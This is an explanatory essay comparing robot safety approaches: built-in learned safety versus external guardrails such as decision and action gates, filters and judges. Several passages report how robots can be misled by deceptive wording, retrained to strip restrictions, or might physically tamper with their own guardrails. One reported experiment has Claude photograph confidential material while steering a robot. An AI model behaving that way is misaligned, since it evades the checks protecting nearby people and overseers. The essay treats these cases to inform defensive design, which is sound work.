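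Agility has an easier task than Google DeepMind in one respect. Its detector only has to detect whether a person is nearby, and testers can measure its accuracy with people of different sizes, in different clothes and in poor light. ER 2 has to assess an open-ended range of instructions and hazards, for which nobody can assemble a complete test. Because Digit's detector has such a narrow task, other parts of the system must handle semantic harm. The detector could help keep Digit from hitting a worker, but it would not detect Digit loading a dangerous part into a machine.

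### The cost of stopping

Each stop protects people by interrupting Digit's work. *Built for the Real World* doesn't say how much time is lost, but the loss depends on how often Digit stops and for how long. If Digit needs 20 seconds to sit, wait and stand up again, 12 stops an hour take four minutes, or 7% of its working time. At one stop a minute, the loss is 33%. By comparison, Claims Journal reports that the battery lasts 90 minutes and charges in nine, so charging takes about 9% of each cycle.

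Barriers also take up floor space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told the same outlet that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, those enclosures would occupy 30,000 square feet. A customer could reasonably accept many interruptions to recover that space, particularly in aisles where few people walk.

Earlier warning would reduce the interruptions without making the robot less cautious. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a worker stop a robot and on systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. A sensor covering the far side of a corner could give Digit time to slow down or choose another route instead of sitting down. Agility plans to ship Digit 5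 in 2027, and customers will then be able to measure how often it sits down in busy aisles.

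## The argument over where safety should sit

Google DeepMind and Agility Robotics both combine learned and enforced layers. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, arguing that robots in open environments cannot be reliably safe without separate safety mechanisms. Their position paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, concerns robots that run on foundation models (large pretrained networks such as language models and VLAs) and reports no experiments.

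### Three kinds of safety and where to put them

Kim, Chen and colleagues divide safety into three kinds:

- Action safety: the robot's motion stays within physical limits on collisions, joint angles and force.
- Decision safety: what the robot does is appropriate in context. Putting a soft toy on a hot stove breaks no physical limit but is still dangerous.
- Human-centered safety: people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over time.

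Action safety roughly corresponds to avoiding physical harm, and decision safety to avoiding semantic harm. Human-centered safety covers cases that neither would catch. For example, a robot arm may swing past a worker's head at a distance the collision filter permits, but the worker may flinch into a shelf or stop using the robot.

Researchers disagree about where to put these protections. Some want to build safety into the model, so that it proposes safe actions to begin with. Others add external mechanisms, which Kim, Chen and colleagues sort by the kind of safety each one addresses.

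| Where safety sits | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Human feedback, written principles, safety data in pretraining | Nothing stops an unsafe command once the model errs |
| Outside, checking actions | Safety filters, industrial standards | Semantic hazards and harmful intent |
| Outside, checking decisions | Language-model judges, world models, uncertainty estimates | Physical safety during motion, and the judge's own errors |
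| Outside, adapting to people | Preference learning, models of intent and trust | Firm limits when the system misreads someone |

Engineers can use learning from people either to train a policy or to tune a separate module, so both approaches can include it.

### The proposed guardrail

Kim, Chen and colleagues propose a guardrail outside the model that covers all three kinds of safety. A monitoring layer estimates the risk in the robot's perception, plans and commands, and an intervention layer acts on those estimates through two gates. The decision gate checks a plan and can reject it, request a new one or ask the user for clarification. The action gate corrects motor commands, as the filters in earlier cases do, and every command has to pass through it.

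The guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. Each of its modules should have one job, so engineers can test or replace one without retraining the rest.

In the main example of the proposed design, a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child comes in. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there holding the pan. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer instead converts the risk of burns into a larger keep-out distance, 1.0 m rather than the 0.3 m that would be enough to avoid collisions. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther from the child.

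This coordination also keeps each module from adding its own full safety margin. If the cameras' estimate of an object's position is uncertain mainly in one direction, the monitor can report that direction to the action gate, which can then add 8 cm of margin along it and only 2 cm across it.

The pan example works because engineers can express the danger of burns as a distance. They can't do that for the danger of handing a patient the wrong tablet, so the decision gate alone has to prevent that mistake.

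### The case for separating safety

The argument for the guardrail comes down to four premises:

- Catastrophic failures are rare, so a model sees few or none of them in training.
- Safety requirements change after deployment, along with tasks, users and expectations.
- When a model's judgment fails, nothing inside the same model stops the resulting action.
- A separate mechanism that handles one kind of safety leaves the others uncovered.

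Kim, Chen and colleagues conclude that a robot needs separate mechanisms for all three kinds, and that no command should be able to bypass them.

Catastrophes may be too rare to appear in training data. A hazard that occurs once in 100,000 episodes would be missing from a set of 20,000 demonstrations about 82% of the time. SafeVLA made accidents common in simulation, but only for hazards its developers had thought of. A geometric filter in the action gate needs no examples, because it calculates the cart's stopping distance from its speed and brakes. A vision-language model in the decision gate, however, also learned from data with few catastrophes in it. Rarity is therefore a better argument for a separate action gate than for a separate decision gate.

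Rules that people can edit are better suited to changing requirements. If a hospital bans robots from rooms where patients are using oxygen, an engineer can add the ban to a separate module and test that module. Teaching a policy the same ban means retraining it and rechecking everything else it does. But developers can also put a new rule in a model's prompt, as Google DeepMind does with its constitutions, so the need for editable rules doesn't by itself require a separate filter. Changing a filter may also mean retraining the policy to keep it useful.

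The premise about failed judgment has the most direct evidence. In *Beyond alignment*, a *Science Robotics* article, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for layered guardrails because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. Such attacks can work through wording alone, and a model that has accepted a misleading description of its task has no basis for rejecting the motions that follow. Barez, a coauthor of the article, therefore asks for "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right" in the essay *AI robots can go rogue* (2026). Barez's examples are a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

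These layers still depend on other components working correctly. A zone around a person requires a detector that finds the person, and that detector is usually a neural network. But its job is much narrower than the planner's, and misleading instructions to the planner don't change what the detector picks up. The brake needs more care, because a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone.

Developers may also lose control of the model. The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit, expects in its white paper *The Case for Physical AI Safety* that robot models will run on the robots, because network connections are slow and can drop. That would make it easier for hackers or users to retrain a model and remove its learned restrictions. A filter on a separate, locked controller would survive such retraining.

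The institute also describes an experiment in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material for a user, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. This is good evidence that learned restrictions may not carry over from chat to robots. But a collision filter would also have allowed the photograph. Only a check on decisions could have stopped it, which supports the premise that one kind of mechanism is not enough.

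### The case for learning safety

Nobody can list every harm in advance. In a 2026 essay launching a research group on physical AI, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson give the example of a kitchen with a child in it, where so many scenes are possible that a specification of safe behavior may be "incomplete in ways we cannot enumerate in advance". They add that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm from impact, which leaves out a robot giving a toddler a knife. A self-driving car can treat nearly all contact as failure, but most household and factory tasks require contact, so forbidding it is not a solution there.

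George Pappas, senior author on the *Science Robotics* article, argues in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that robots need "the judgment to recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous". He gives the example of pouring hot water into a mug versus onto someone's hand. A policy with that judgment would stop pouring when a hand appeared, even if no engineer had written a rule about hands and mugs.

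Two of the three defenses that Penn Engineering lists in the article act on the model itself: training data about safety and explicit rules in the prompt. The third is external, a set of checkpoints at several stages of the robot's software.

Some evidence suggests that a VLA could acquire this judgment. The institute's founders studied the internals of such models and found that concepts from the original image-and-text training survive robot training and influence the model's behavior. They also say that researchers poorly understand how these concepts combine with actions. However, Alt and colleagues note that models that identify a risk in the abstract have failed to act safely in concrete situations. The results for π0 in *HAZARDARENA* are also discouraging.

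Learned judgment also has an advantage when every available action does some harm. Suppose the cart is carrying hot soup at 1.3 m/s when a person appears 1.0 m ahead. Braking at 2 m/s² stops it in 0.42 m, outside the 0.4 m margin around the person, but throws the soup forward. Braking at 1 m/s² keeps the soup in the bowl but stops the cart after about 0.85 m, 15 cm short of the person and well inside the margin.

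If the filter treats both the margin and the spill as absolute limits, its quadratic program has no solution. Engineers can instead let the program exceed each limit by an amount ξ at a price ρ, as in the LIBERO-Safety filter:

minimize ‖u − u_nominal‖² + ρ_margin ξ_margin + ρ_spill ξ_spill

The ratio between the two penalties determines whether the cart comes too close or risks scalding someone. This ratio reflects a judgment about which harm is worse, which control theory does not supply. People could supply it by comparing clips of the two outcomes, and most would presumably choose the near miss. The filter could then use their answer, so the example shows that learned judgment is needed, but not that the policy must make the final decision.

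A policy that respects a limit on its own also gives the filter little to correct. Huang and colleagues found that corrections can push a VLA into situations where it has not learned how to finish its task. Kim, Chen and colleagues agree that this matters, and want policies to learn to stop proposing actions that the gates will reject. The separation theorem shows that, with a perfect filter, such training need not reduce safe performance.

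Alt and colleagues raise a more speculative problem for separate mechanisms, which is that a sufficiently capable robot might physically modify itself to remove its guardrails. When engineers call a gate impossible to bypass, they usually mean that software commands cannot reach the motors by another route, which does not prevent the robot from physically tampering with the controller. The scenario is remote for an arm that drops sponges, but if it ever becomes realistic, the robot's learned goals will matter even with a sound filter in place.

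### When the judge is learned too

The decision gate requires the knowledge that metal is dangerous in a microwave and that a toddler should not have a knife. Homes present such a range of situations that this knowledge has to come largely from a learned model. Alt and colleagues observe that even checking whether the world is in a safe state "involves perception and interpretation by unsafe AI systems". Current judges make mistakes, as GPT-4o did when it listed hazards for the kitchen robot.

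A fallible judge is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the policy. Suppose a policy faces 1,000 dangerous situations and chooses a harmful action in 100 of them, while a separate judge would miss the danger in 100. If their errors are unrelated, they overlap in about 10 situations, and the judge blocks about 90 of the 100 harmful actions. If half of the judge's errors occur where the policy also errs, the judge blocks only 50. If both err in the same 100 situations, it blocks none. Each model scores 90% in all three cases, so a buyer can't tell from their separate scores how much protection the judge adds.

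Kim, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, and therefore blind spots. They call for ways to measure this overlap. Their main reply is that the guardrail's assurance comes from a clear boundary of authority and does not depend on any one model being correct. Every proposal must pass the gates, auditors can examine the gates separately, and engineers can replace a weak module.

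This reply succeeds for the action gate. Given correct positions and a sound model of the robot, geometry and physics determine whether the arm can avoid a collision, regardless of the policy's goal. For the decision gate, the boundary guarantees only that the robot consults the judge, so if the judge approves putting the metal cup in the microwave, the robot will put it there. Engineers can find and fix such errors by auditing or replacing the judge, but this does not prove that the next decision will be safe.

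The paper's central claim also relies on a standard that its own proposal does not meet. Kim, Chen and colleagues reject other designs because those designs cannot "ensure" all three kinds of safety at once, but a guardrail with a learned judge cannot ensure decision safety either. If the standard is a large enough reduction in risk, a well-trained policy might meet it on its own in some settings, and only experiments could show that a guardrail is necessary. The most useful experiment would count how often the policy and the judge fail together.

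The design is weakest for the robots at the center of this dispute. An end-to-end VLA produces motor commands without a readable plan, so in Kim, Chen and colleagues' own example of such a robot, the decision gate has nothing to check and is left out. The monitor relies partly on the VLA's uncertainty about its next action, but a VLA that never learned about metal and microwaves could be completely certain where to put the cup. The monitor also uses the VLA's attention to locate the risk, which weakens the independence that Kim, Chen and colleagues ask for, much as it does in Park and colleagues' collision filter. The decision gate can check more in a robot whose planner writes out its steps before a VLA carries them out.

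The decision gate's delay is another constraint. Kim, Chen and colleagues suggest that the action gate could make the robot more cautious until the decision gate finishes. The vision-language model on one of the mobile robots described earlier took four seconds to answer. In that time, a cart moving at 0.3 m/s would travel 1.2 m. With 0.6 m of clearance, it would have to slow to below 0.15 m/s or stop.

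### Needs as constraints

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human–AI Safety*, distinguish people's values, which an AI system should satisfy as well as it can, from their critical needs, which it must never violate. They put values in the system's objective and treat critical needs as hard constraints. For example, someone may value a quick lunch, but no amount of time saved would compensate them for an electric shock.

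They extend safety filters from motions to conversations. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Take a bowl" sounds harmless, but the child might put a metal bowl in the microwave, so the filter should change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. To find such dangers, the filter computes

V(z) = max over the AI's policy of min over the person's behavior of min over time of ℓ(z_t)

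Here z is the AI's internal state, which summarizes its information about the person and the world, and ℓ is the safety margin. This is the game from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the person as the disturbance.

Suppose ℓ is 1 normally and −1 once metal is in a running microwave. If the chatbot says only "take a bowl" and cannot intervene again, the child's worst response gives a value of −1. With the better advice, the value is 1 if the designer assumes the child will follow it, but still −1 if the designer assumes the child might ignore it. In the second case, the chatbot may have to tell the child to fetch an adult. Bajcsy and Fisac want these assumptions to be "appropriately pessimistic", and suggest using language models to predict how people might respond.

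A filter of this kind could in principle stop a robot from telling someone that the stove is off when it is on. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the conversation starts in a state the filter classifies as safe, and the person behaves as assumed, the system never enters the failure set, whatever the task policy proposes.

Bajcsy and Fisac, however, define that failure set as the states in which the AI believes a need may have been violated, because a chatbot often cannot observe harm directly, such as when a remark hurts someone. A system that does not know metal can start a fire in a microwave can therefore satisfy the theorem while the kitchen catches fire. They propose to fill in the failure set from explicit rules, the common sense of AI models and personal feedback, such as a user's report of a severe allergy. They also concede that learned components will probably limit engineers to statistical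 assurances for the foreseeable future, which leave room for rare disasters.

Bajcsy and Fisac disagree with Kim, Chen and colleagues about how closely a filter should depend on the model it guards. Bajcsy and Fisac's filter uses the base model's internal state, and they consider it a strength that the filter will improve as models do. Kim, Chen and colleagues want monitors to avoid internal states unless the model explicitly exposes them, so that the monitor and the model do not fail together. In maze experiments by Mootz and colleagues, a filter with its own encoder approved far fewer unsafe actions near the block than one that used the world model's encoder, which favors separation on this point.

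### What preferences leave out

Both designs need some account of what people consider acceptable, which developers often get by asking people for their preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this leaves out too much. A preference shows which option someone favours but not why. People form preferences from reasons, values and social norms, so a model that learns only from their choices may generalise wrongly to new situations. For example, pressing on someone's sore shoulder may be acceptable for a physiotherapy robot but not for a kitchen robot, even if the discomfort is the same, because the robots have different jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues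 therefore want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not reject preference data. When annotators choose the safer of two clips, they are usually applying a standard of safety rather than reporting what they would enjoy, so their choices are evidence about that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a learned reward is adequate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. That could describe a robot sorting parcels in an empty room, but a home robot will face choices that people do not want to settle by adding up scores.

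Averaging annotators' preferences is also a problem when a few people bear most of the risk. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators prefer a robot that takes a fast route close to people, and the 10 who object all walk with a frame and cannot step aside. The Bradley-Terry model scores the fast route ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the alternative. For judgments about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to those most affected, or even all of it to the person with the strongest objection. That person's objection would then act as a constraint, ruling out the route however much time it saved the others.

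*Alignment is social* argues that human societies get people to behave well by classifying behavior as acceptable or unacceptable, without giving everyone the same preferences. This classification looks more like a failure set than a reward.

These arguments favor limits over a single score, but they don't settle whether developers should apply those limits in training or while the robot runs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend temporal logic, the notation used for shields, for preferences that a sum of momentary rewards cannot easily express, such as wanting someone to keep a promise. They suggest that formal reasoning systems could check a learned model's output, which is close to what a decision gate does. But their models of human choice also include constrained maximization, in which some values must stay within a range while the person maximizes others. SafeVLA applied a constraint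 of this kind in training and had no filter.

It also leaves a large role for learning. Concepts such as "helpful" or "careless" combine description with judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may approximate what these concepts mean because the models learned from human text, but they doubt that the models reason reliably about norms by themselves. Written principles don't remove the difficulty. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that unstructured text leaves open what a value is. Two models could interpret "be careful with sharp objects" in a robot's constitution differently and permit different actions.

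Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to help negotiate its standards. Explicit rules, whether in a gate or a prompt, make this easier because people can read them and ask for changes. For example, a patients' group could ask to change a rule about when a hospital robot may touch someone.
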